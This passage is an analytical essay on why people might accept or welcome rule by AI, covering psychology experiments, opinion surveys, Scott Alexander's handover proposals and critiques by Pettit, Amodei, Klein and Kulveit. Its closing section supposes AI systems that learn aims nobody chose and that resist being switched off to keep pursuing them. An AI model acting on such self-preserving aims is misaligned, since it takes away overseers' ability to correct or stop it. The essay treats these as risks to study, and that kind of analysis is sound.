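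A superintelligence that ran the country would make a better magic helper than any human leader, because it might actually be able to solve most problems. Conformity could lead to machine rule less visibly. Someone who asks a chatbot what to think about each news story, and later remembers the answers as personal convictions, has handed over some control without noticing or wanting to.

Fromm's history is very broad, and parts of it no longer hold up against later research. He emphasised the lower middle class as the main source of Nazi support, but later voting studies found that the party drew votes from every class. People in some very individualistic countries, such as Denmark and the Netherlands, are also among the most satisfied with their lives, so freedom can't be unbearable in itself. Fromm could answer that such countries give people secure work and plenty of clubs and associations,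 which provide the "freedom to" that he thought people needed. His theory would then predict that lonely and insecure people find machine rule more attractive than their neighbours do, which researchers could easily test.

### The burden of responsibility

Experiments on delegation suggest that people sometimes give up a choice to avoid being responsible for it. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham (2016) found that participants were more likely to pass on a choice when it would affect somebody else, especially if all the options were bad. Participants wanted someone who could officially take the blame, and cared less about whether that person would choose better. Political decisions often affect strangers and offer only bad options, so they are the kind people would most like to pass on.

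A machine might make an excellent scapegoat because nobody can shame it or send it to prison. An official who closed a hospital on an AI system's advice could blame the system, and no colleague would suffer for it. For the same reason, though, it is not obvious that a machine could take the blame.

Relief at not choosing doesn't always make people want to give up the choice. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors had usually made the decision, while in the United States the parents had. The researchers also asked volunteers to imagine being in this position. People who made the choice themselves felt worse than people whose doctor made it, but they disliked the idea of giving it up. Voters might likewise vote against machine rule even if they would feel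 better under it.

Rudolf Laine thinks modern institutions have prepared people to obey machines. When something goes wrong in a hospital or a ministry, "I followed the approved procedure" is an acceptable defence, but "I trusted my own judgement" usually is not. Institutions respond to each failure by adding rules, until any decision that rests on a person's judgement looks suspect. Laine sees obeying an AI system as the last stage of this process, in which an official who does what the system recommends makes no choice and so cannot be guilty of a bad one.

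This is a plausible account of some offices, but Laine offers it as cultural criticism and does not test it. Procedure can also make people less obedient. A written rule lets a citizen see why an official refused a permit, and appeal if the official broke the rule. People who are used to that protection might be the first to object to an AI system that gave no reasons. Researchers could test whether people who work under strict procedures, such as nurses and civil servants, are more or less willing than business owners to let AI systems make public decisions.

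### Surveys on replacing politicians

In 2019, IE University in Spain asked people in eight European countries how far they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour, with support at 43% in the Netherlands and 31% in Britain. In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in eleven countries a different question, whether they supported replacing some members of parliament with an AI that would have access to respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, with the most support in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%). In China 75% supported the proposal, while 60% of Americans opposed it.

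Support probably did not double in two years. The second survey covered a different list of countries, and its question combined two proposals, one of which, cutting the number of politicians, is popular by itself. In September 2020, a few months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters had approved a cut in their parliament from 945 members to 600. Some of the Italians who said yes to the AI may have just wanted fewer politicians. Opinion barely moved in the Netherlands and Britain, where 56% and 69% of respondents opposed the proposal in 2021. At most 44% and 31% can therefore have supported it, almost exactly the shares that had favoured decisions by AI in 2019.

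Younger people seem more willing. In the university's 2024 survey, about a third of Europeans aged 18 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, a far larger share than among pensioners. Results also varied widely in the American polls described earlier. Together, these surveys suggest that a large minority will consider the idea when it is presented as a reform of government, and that many people have no settled opinion.

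Distrust of politicians explains part of this support. In *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders* (2021), Nicolas Spatola and Karl MacDorman report experiments in which people accepted artificial decision-makers more readily when they considered their leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. Anxiety about the state of the world had a similar effect, which fits Fromm's idea of the magic helper. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch showed the most support of any Europeans in 2019, and they trust their government more than most Europeans do.

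It is also unclear whether people who distrust politicians want to be rid of politics or only of bad politicians. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans would rather not take part in politics, and would happily leave it to decision-makers who had nothing to gain. The promised AI ruler fits that description well. But when Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) offered Americans the chance to discuss policy with their member of Congress, those most put off by ordinary party politics were among the most willing to take part. If they are typical, much of the apparent wish to be relieved of self-government is a wish for a better version of it.

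Even people who dislike politicians may not see a machine as a legitimate replacement. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge decisions made by European Union politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants rated the procedures and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but tended to see decisions made by the AI system alone as illegitimate.

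### Five proposals for government by AI

Scott Alexander, who distinguished handoverism from successionism, has made the most detailed case for handing over control. In October 2026 he argued that the state is a service provider and that what matters is how well it supplies public order, coordination and help for the poor. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, a city would be right to use them. Alexander sees no reason to exempt lawmakers or the president, whom people already call a public servant. He suspects that those who disagree see the state as the expression of a people and want one of their own in charge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Alexander's names for five proposals, from weakest to strongest.

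"Kemalist AI" takes its name from Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army long regarded itself as the guardian of his republic. Alexander points out that would-be tyrants now need workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce their orders, and both may refuse. AI could replace both. A president who alone commanded the robot army could seize power, and if several officials had to agree on its orders, they could seize power together. Requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order would solve the problem, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen. He therefore proposes AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and would disobey anyone who tried to overthrow it. People would still elect the government and write the laws.

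In "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for election. Alexander asks readers to imagine that the AI agrees with them more than any human candidate does, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and knows when to consult others. He thinks voters who rejected it on principle would be choosing worse government and more avoidable deaths and poverty because they disliked what it was made of.

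The "Parliament of Angels" gives every citizen a personal AI representative. The citizen teaches it their political views, perhaps by writing essays or answering a questionnaire, and it then spends thousands of hours studying bills and negotiating with everyone else's representatives. This addresses a familiar weakness of direct democracy, which is that few voters read bills to the end. In Alexander's example from California, a lobby could propose an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and, in a clause hidden near the end, gives the lobby ten billion dollars. An AI representative would read that clause. A citizen could overrule their representative and vote in person at any time.

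The fourth proposal is called "Night Watchman", a term philosophers use for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The name suggests an AI that keeps the peace and lets people run everything else.

The last is "God". Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

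Someone who loved politics and felt no relief at giving it up could still accept every step of this argument, provided that the machines really did govern better. The argument's success depends on whether good results are all that people should want from a government, and on whether anyone could know in advance that the results would be good.

### A kind master

The comparison with rubbish collection is weakest when it comes to dismissal, because nobody could dismiss the AI in Alexander's last proposal. A city that dislikes its rubbish collectors can hire others, whether robots or people, since the city council is still in charge.

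The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains why this matters even if the ruler is good. In *Republicanism* (1997) he imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. He has good reason to flatter the master and watch his moods, since the permission could end at any moment. Pettit concludes that people are free only if no one has the power to interfere with them at will. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he gives the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and denies her little, but she still depends on his permission.

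Pettit thinks governments can tax and punish people without dominating them, provided citizens share control of the government equally and can challenge its decisions. By that standard, an AI president whom voters could remove and judges could overrule would be no more of a master than a human president is. The objection applies equally to a wise human king, so it does not depend on wanting a ruler of one's own kind, although Alexander suspects it does.

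Pettit's test also changes the order of the five proposals. The Parliament of Angels passes most easily, since each citizen can overrule their own representative. Kemalist AI creates an armed force that no one can disarm, though it looks like the most cautious proposal. If voters lawfully amended the constitution to postpone elections during an epidemic, the AI soldiers would have to decide whether this was democracy or its overthrow, and nobody could overrule them. Turkey's generals removed elected governments more than once in the name of protecting the republic. Alexander replies that every democracy already depends on what its soldiers believe, though he admits his version would be more final. But human soldiers retire, argue with each other and have to live under whatever government they protect.

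A defender of the godlike AI has a better reply in Pettit's original definition, which called power arbitrary when nothing forced its holder to track the interests and ideas of the people affected. A kind master could turn cruel, but a perfectly aligned machine could not, because tracking people's interests would be built into it. Its power might therefore not be arbitrary in this sense. Pettit later put more weight on whether the people affected control the power, and by that standard the machine is still a master. The disagreement then narrows to whether being able to overrule a ruler is only a protection against bad rule, which a guarantee of good rule would make unnecessary, or is part of what makes people free, which no guarantee could replace.

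But no such guarantee exists, and without one the insurance is very valuable. Suppose a good government has a 1% chance each year of turning bad. If people can never remove it, it has a 63% chance of turning bad within a century, and they should expect about 37 years of bad government in that time. If they can replace it with a good one after four bad years, they should expect about four. These figures are invented, and voters sometimes choose a bad replacement. But a permanent ruler would have to be extraordinarily reliable to make up for the loss of elections.

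### Consent and usefulness

Teslo makes both kinds of objection in *Handing over humanity*. She doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and she thinks the promised utopia leaves out much of what makes human life good and looks much more like a dystopia. People would be comfortably maintained but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She finds it hard to say what democracy would mean for them, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

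Better science might remove her doubt about benevolence, but it would not resolve her question about consent. A worldwide referendum might show that the people now living agreed, but their grandchildren, who would have had no vote, would inherit a ruler they could not remove. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which people sold themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future use of it.

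Teslo's worry about usefulness is a weaker argument against machine government, because machines could do all the work while people governed themselves, or govern while people kept their jobs. Parents, friends and choir members also need each other in ways that have little to do with the economy. But she is right that many people want others to depend on them, and this desire works against any relief they might feel at being free of responsibility.

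Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects the idea that an AI could be aligned with humanity as a whole, because every person and every group has conflicting wishes. Any permanent settlement would therefore leave permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou, who was expecting the birth of a daughter, wanted the words "I do not consent" on record. Existing governments also have losers who never consented, but people who lose an election can try to win the next one.

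### Amodei's statement

The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Supporters often point to self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that by the same reasoning it would be irrational or even unethical to keep control of anything machines do better. Mills also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that pictured a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

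In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute this view to him. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

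This contradicts Alexander's premise that a state is only a service, and it doesn't depend on machines governing badly. "Never" is probably too strong. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates, partly because independent experts do it better than politicians facing an election. But parliaments can take that power back, so a more defensible principle would be that people should not permanently trade away self-government.

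Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating tasks could save many lives, but he would limit it where it might destroy jobs too quickly or let AI systems build their successors without meaningful human supervision. Governing and doing tasks are hard to separate in practice. An AI system that decides which patients get a hospital bed is doing a task, but if similar systems also set school places, prison sentences and taxes, they are doing much of what a government does. Mills notes that Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps by standards derived from human values.

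Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build machines that can replace human workers in general, which no public has ever voted for. Societies rarely vote on inventions in advance. Legislatures could regulate cars after seeing their effects, but a superintelligence might leave no second chance. Lovely's objection applies equally to Amodei's competitors. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and his company is building the same kind of system.

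### Klein's button

In a *New York Times* column on 18 October 2026, the journalist Ezra Klein asked readers to imagine a large red button that Americans could press to make China the world's leading power. China would be so far ahead that Americans could hardly understand what was happening in science, business or world politics, and they would never regain control. In return they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy, wonderful entertainment, machines to do their work and drugs to keep them cheerful. Klein then replaced China with AI in the example. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) gives the column's title as *Would You Press This Button?*, and a Bulgarian website published a translation titled *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*.

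He expects companies to let AI systems make more decisions because their competitors do, armies to do it to act faster, and individuals to do it to save themselves trouble. He doesn't expect anyone to face a real button, but he thinks these steps, each reasonable on its own, may together amount to pressing it. He also thinks human control cannot be separated from human understanding. Fondacaro quotes him as saying that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". According to Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, the column ends without a clear answer.

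Changing the terms of the bargain helps to separate the motives of people who would accept it.

| Offer | Someone who wants relief | Someone who thinks machines govern better | Someone who values self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great wealth, and control is gone for good | Yes | Yes, if the machines are trustworthy | No |
| No extra wealth, and control is gone for good | Yes | No | No |
| Great wealth, and people can take control back | Perhaps, but they must still decide whether to | Yes | Probably |

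The second offer is the most informative, because someone who would still press the button wants to lose control rather than to gain prosperity. Such a person fits Fromm's description. Nobody seems to have put the three offers to a sample of the public, so the number of such people is unknown.

Alexander's argument implies that the answer to Klein's original offer depends on who receives control. China has its own interests, and Americans would be relying on its goodwill. An aligned AI would by definition aim for what was good for them, so a handoverist can refuse to press the button in the parable and still favor handing control to such an AI. But nobody can yet verify that an AI is aligned enough for this, and a handoverist who puts human interests first should not hand over control until somebody can.

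Pettit's argument implies refusing in both cases, because the wealth would be like Nora's allowance, generous but dependent on someone else's will. Amodei's principle also implies refusing, because the bargain exchanges self-determination for prosperity. The principle gives less guidance about Klein's small steps, many of which are the kind of automation Amodei thinks desirable. Teslo's question about consent applies to the button itself, since one person pressing it would decide for everyone.

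Fondacaro, who has worked on law and psychology, thinks Klein worries about the wrong kind of control. Most people have never understood the science they depend on or met those who make the important decisions. They control hospital scanners through licensing, regulation and the courts, without understanding the physics. Research on fair procedures suggests to him that people feel in charge of their lives when they have a real say at work, in their schools and in public institutions, and machines at the frontier of mathematics need not take that away.

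This answers Klein's claim about understanding well, but it makes the permanence of the bargain look worse. Courts and regulators can restrain a technology only while they can still order changes to it. A patient who knows nothing about scanners is protected because somebody can switch one off. After the button is pressed, people might still have a say in everything else, but no power to decide whether it counts.

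## Do people welcome it because they think it cannot be stopped?

Ezra Klein's readers can refuse to press his button, but some people who build AI do not believe anyone has this choice. One of them is the resigned employee of a large AI company whom Teslo quoted in November 2026. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought people could no longer stop superintelligence and that it would lead to machine rule. He added that benevolent rule would still be much better than what he feared most, everyone dying.

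Such resignation may turn into approval over time, because it is unpleasant to keep hating something one cannot prevent. Someone who changed this way would first believe that machine rule was inevitable and later find reasons to like it.

### Kulveit's explanation

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do. The American psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the idea in 1957. A smoker who knows that smoking kills can relieve the discomfort by quitting, but deciding that the evidence is exaggerated is easier.

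Kulveit finds five sources of tension in the way people think about AI:

- People who build AI mostly know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they build it anyway. They also want to think of themselves as good.
- AI may make human skills and achievements obsolete, which is sad even if nobody dies.
- The thought that everyone might die is dreadful, so people are tempted to play down the danger or to see the outcome in a better light.
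- People like to be on the winning side, and so feel pressure to embrace whatever seems bound to happen.
- Centuries of experience have taught people that technology improves life, and warnings about AI contradict that lesson.

He expects people under this pressure to look for a story in which AI developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Several common stories relieve part of the pressure. A developer may say that responsible people should build the technology before irresponsible people do, that anyone who cares about safety has to be close to the work, or that the danger is small. Successionism is rarer, but it can relieve all five tensions at once. If machines are humanity's worthy heirs, their builders are doing something noble, and even human extinction would be a kind of progress.

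Kulveit lists ready-made ideas that people can combine to justify welcoming machine succession, including contempt for humanity, moral concern for machines and admiration for the strong who replace the weak. Another is that history is heading towards machine succession whatever anyone does. As an example of talk about inevitability, he quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who argue that people can speed up the AI revolution or leave it to somebody else, but cannot prevent it. An engineer who believes this has less reason to feel guilty, since he thinks the same thing would have happened without him.

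The last step is cultural selection, in which combinations of ideas that relieve a common discomfort spread whether or not they are true. Ideas also spread for other reasons, for example because they lead to accurate predictions or include an instruction to recruit others. The mechanism does not show that successionism is mistaken. Kulveit believes it is false and dangerous, but gives separate reasons for that in an appendix.

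Readers who replied to the essay found weaknesses in it. One suspected Kulveit of assuming that successionists share his own feelings. This reader thought most of them assume technology makes life better, and so never feel the fear or sadness that successionism is supposed to relieve. If Kulveit answered that they are cheerful because the relief has already worked, then both distress and cheerfulness would count as evidence for his theory, and it is hard to see what would count against it. Another reader, who favours building powerful AI partly because it might survive if humanity destroyed itself, does not work in AI and so has no guilt about building it that successionism could relieve.

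The employee's situation fits Kulveit's description well, since he is helping to build something he fears might kill everyone. Yet he has not adopted a comforting story about it. Machine rule looks better when he compares it with extinction, but that comparison may simply be accurate, just as a patient can prefer losing a leg to dying without deceiving himself about the loss.

### When people act as if nothing can be done

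The employee's weakest claim is that superintelligence can no longer be stopped. Governments have restrained some technologies, such as human reproductive cloning, though AI is worth far more money and has more powerful supporters. The chance of stopping superintelligence also depends partly on whether people believe it is possible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses a bank run to illustrate how a belief can make itself true. If enough customers think that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The paper argues that the effects of AI will likewise depend on how people interpret it, and criticises forecasts in which societies never reflect on what is happening to them. Legislators who think regulating AI is hopeless may not attempt it, and companies that expect no limits have good reason to race each other.

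Something like this may have happened in the US Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often spoke of AI development as unavoidable. Sam Altman said OpenAI could either give society time to adjust to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause AI were not feasible. The paper points out that assuming AI is inevitable makes a legislator's job easier, because it removes the hardest question. The hearings cannot show that the witnesses changed Blumenthal's mind, since he may already have held this opinion.

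### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

Experiments suggest that people come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely. When people find merits in something unpleasant that they expect to get, psychologists call it a "sweet lemon" rationalisation. It is the opposite of what happens in Aesop's fable, where a fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost looked for both changes in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

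Republicans found Gore more desirable when they read that he was likely to win, and Bush less desirable when they read that he was likely to lose. Democrats also found Gore less desirable when his chances looked poor. They rated Bush slightly higher when his chances looked good, but that difference could have been due to chance. The forecast did not affect the ratings of people who supported neither party, perhaps because they had less at stake.

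In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small change in their tuition fees. Students disliked a large increase less when they thought it more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when they thought it less likely. The probability of a small change made no difference. On average, though, the students still greatly preferred lower fees to higher ones, and expecting an increase did not make them enthusiastic about it.

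These results would explain why somebody might gradually accept machine rule. But people often fight changes they dislike. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons tried to find out when they do so in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012). "Reactance" is the tendency to value a freedom more when someone threatens to take it away.

The researchers told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third that it would do so if most officials voted for the change, as they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who were told the change was certain liked it more, while those who were told it was only likely tended to like it less. Both effects came from students who often drove in the city, and among them the two effects were about the same size.

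A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants who read that a ban in the United States was certain said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still reject it said it mattered more, even if the chance of rejection was small. When the ban applied to India, its certainty made no clear difference. This helps rule out the possibility that people took the ban's certainty as a sign that it was sensible, because they would have done the same for India.

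The two papers partly conflict. Students disliked a large fee increase less when it had an 80% chance of happening, but drivers resisted a phone ban when it was very likely. This may be because the students could not vote on the university's fees, while the drivers were reading about a decision that elected officials might still reverse. If so, what people think they can do about an outcome may matter more than how likely they think it is. The experiments were also small, with about 25 or 30 people in each of Laurin's groups, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

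Laurin and colleagues add that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when the changes are certain. They imagine the US government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. Human extinction would be much worse than that, so a person who was sure of it might feel only horror. Machine rule that arrived gradually and brought prosperity would be easier to get used to.

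### After the change arrives

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied three real events to see whether people liked a change more once it had taken effect. The first was San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 50 residents surveyed the week after the ban began viewed it more favourably than 29 others surveyed the day before.

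Laurin surveyed 127 smokers just before Ontario banned smoking on restaurant patios and in parks, and 121 just after. All of them had earlier estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers surveyed just before the ban did not lower their estimates, but those surveyed after it did, as if to persuade themselves that they were not losing much.

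The largest study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days afterward, nearly twice as many became more positive about his presidency as became more negative. The shift appeared even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly that day. Laurin registered the plan for this study in advance, which makes it the most convincing of the three.

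Opinion seems to shift more on some issues than on others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognised them in *Roe v. Wade*, whereas its decision on same-sex marriage shifted opinion less. Such changes could also have other causes, such as the arguments people hear in the court's ruling.

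If a similar shift followed a handover to AI, a poll taken afterwards would be poor evidence that people had been right to agree to it, since they might approve partly because they were stuck with it. A poll taken beforehand could exaggerate how unhappy people would be. Neither poll could show whether the handover was legitimate.

### People who cause the outcome themselves

Voters and smokers had little control over these events, but the AI developers Kulveit describes are helping to bring about what they fear. Psychologists usually study this kind of dissonance by asking people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Those who feel they chose to write it should experience more discomfort than those who were following instructions, and so should move further towards the essay's view.

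Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. In the replication, stressing that participants were free to refuse made no detectable difference to how much they changed their minds.

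Supporters of the theory replied that even the participants whom researchers simply told to write the essay had felt fairly free. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answers that in nine earlier studies the equivalent group had felt even freer, and psychologists had still counted those studies as support. The paper does not claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance, but it warns that the theory allows so many ways to reduce discomfort that it risks becoming impossible to refute. It also reports that most earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than 25 people per group.

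One result from the large study may still help explain opinions in AI companies. People who wrote against their own view moved closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral, whether or not the researchers had stressed that they had a choice. Perhaps they persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. An engineer who often defends AI to worried relatives could come to believe the defence in the same way, without having any guilt to relieve.

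### What the theory predicts about AI

If people welcome machine rule partly because it seems inevitable, approval should rise as they become more certain it will happen. Kay and colleagues' results suggest a gradual rise, while Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that people will resist until they see no way out, and only then soften. Kulveit adds that the pressure to welcome it should grow as very powerful AI gets closer, and should be stronger among people who are socially close to its developers.

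Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on attitudes to machine succession. In the nearest experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but barely changed their views on government safety nets. The researchers varied the arrival date, not how avoidable AI seemed. They also measured worry, and a person could have become more worried and more accepting at the same time.

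There is also some indirect evidence about closeness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that members of the American public who used generative AI more were more supportive of developing AI that has experiences. Using AI may have made them like the idea, or they may have used AI more because they already liked it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, working for the algorithm had made little difference to their views on AI in government. But working under an algorithm for a short time is very different from spending years building one among friends who do the same.

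To test this directly, researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that AI systems will certainly govern within 30 years, a second that they very probably will but voters could still prevent it, and a third that the question is wide open. They would then ask everyone how good or bad such a future would be. Repeating the experiment inside AI companies would show whether certainty has a stronger effect there. Researchers could also follow new employees for several years, alongside applicants whom the companies narrowly turned down. If the two groups began with the same opinions and only the employees grew more favourable, working in AI would be a likely cause.

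Following people over time would also help establish whether the desire or the expectation came first. Wanting something can make people expect it. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, showed 900 people evidence about who would win the 2016 US presidential election. Participants changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. A successionist who calls machine rule inevitable may therefore have wanted it first and become certain later, the reverse of what happened to Kay's Republicans.

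### Does the explanation count against the belief?

Even if researchers ran these tests and Kulveit turned out to be right, that would not show that successionism is false. Concluding that it did would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe anything about chemistry, but later evidence showed that benzene molecules are rings.

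A belief's origin matters when it is the belief's only support. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may happen to be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so. Someone who learns that it is stuck should stop relying on it, but should not conclude that the room is at some other temperature.

A debunking explanation of successionism has to meet three conditions. First, it must be true of the people whose belief it explains, and there is no direct evidence yet that it is. Second, it must describe a process that would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was right. A wish for relief meets this condition, because it would be just as strong if machine succession were a catastrophe. Third, the believers must have no good reasons of their own. This is the hardest condition to meet, because people such as Derek Shiller have published arguments that anyone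 can examine.

One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* thought that such arguments explain most people's views better than discomfort does, and warned that Kulveit's method could discredit nearly every belief. Kulveit replied that ethics is hard enough that people can find impressive arguments for almost anything, so he would expect many to choose a moral theory that suits what they already believe. He also wrote that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he discusses. Shiller's view is close enough to those kinds to make that claim doubtful. It would take a survey of successionists to find out how many reached their view by argument.

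Even a successful debunking would usually weaken a belief only in part. Suppose careful thought would lead 20% of AI developers to approve of machine succession if it were a good thing, but only 5% if it were bad. Approval would then be four times as likely if succession were good, which would make it useful evidence. Now suppose a wish for relief leads another 30% to approve either way. The figures become 50% and 35%, so approval is only about 1.4 times as likely if succession is good. The developers' approval is still evidence, but much weaker.

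Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalisation as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Cushman argues that this can be useful because instincts, habits and customs often contain knowledge that people have never put into words. For example, someone who avoids rotten meat out of disgust, and then decides that it must be unhealthy, has reached a true belief by rationalising. This argument is less convincing for AI, because people have not had time to develop instincts or customs that reflect whether building a superior mind is wise.

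### Explaining the opponents

A critic of Kulveit's essay, whom another reader takes to be the AI researcher Richard Ngo, complained that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He thought somebody could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. He would have preferred three pieces: a neutral one about how belief systems spread, one arguing against successionism, and one explaining why successionism in particular spreads.

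Kulveit accepted that he should have used several examples, and said he had similar concerns about how pessimism about AI spreads. Another reader wondered whether his own very high estimate of the chance of disaster was a comfortable belief, because further bad news would hardly hurt him, and his own failure to save humanity would matter less if it was probably doomed anyway.

Opponents of machine succession could have other motives. Some may be afraid of dying and dislike anything that reminds them of it, though the weak results of experiments on death reminders are a reason not to assume this. A mathematician whose reputation depends on being cleverer than other people could lose status if machines took over mathematics, and a safety researcher's career depends on people believing that AI is dangerous. These interests make their word less reliable, as a developer's salary does, but they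 have no bearing on whether a particular AI system would kill people, which engineers can investigate by testing the system.

Evolution would probably have made humans loyal to other humans whether or not humans had any special value, so this loyalty is poor evidence that they do. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity is the most important thing in the universe. It does little to weaken the position of Bernard Williams, who did not make that claim. He thought people could be loyal to humanity without believing it, much as parents can be loyal to their children without believing they are better than everyone else's.

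Successionists who dismiss loyalty to humanity as a product of evolution also put their own values at risk. Evolution gave people curiosity, a dislike of pain, and the love of offspring that Hans Moravec extended to machines. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit loyalty to humanity, it would also discredit the wish for happy and curious machine descendants.

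## How does this attitude compare with the fear of losing control?

Many people with no theory about humanity's place in the universe oppose machine succession because they fear that companies will build AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off, and that these systems will pursue aims nobody chose. This would happen without anyone agreeing to it, unlike the handover that Scott Alexander defends.

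Welcoming machine successors and fearing a loss of control are less opposed than they may seem. A person can want a successor and still dread most of the ones that companies are likely to build. Someone who fears losing control may also have nothing against conscious, kindly machines.

### How people could lose control

AI companies train a system on enormous numbers of examples and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing out its aims line by line. Two students may both hand in excellent homework, one because she loves the subject and the other because she wants good marks, and their teacher may not find out which is which until there are no more marks to win. Developers face a similar problem with an AI system that behaves well in training.

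Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad aim. This idea is important in Joe Carlsmith's *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of ten philosophical essays on how people should treat minds whose values differ from their own. In a lecture about the series at Stanford University, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess program, which engineers can keep improving at chess without it ever concluding that it should help the poor instead.

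An AI system with almost any aim would have some use for money, computers and freedom from interference. For example, a system built to prove theorems can't prove any after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no feelings or ill will. In his first essay, Carlsmith compares machines more powerful than humans to a second advanced species on Earth. He suggests that chimpanzees would have been wise to think carefully before creating humans, though he admits that this is far from a proof.

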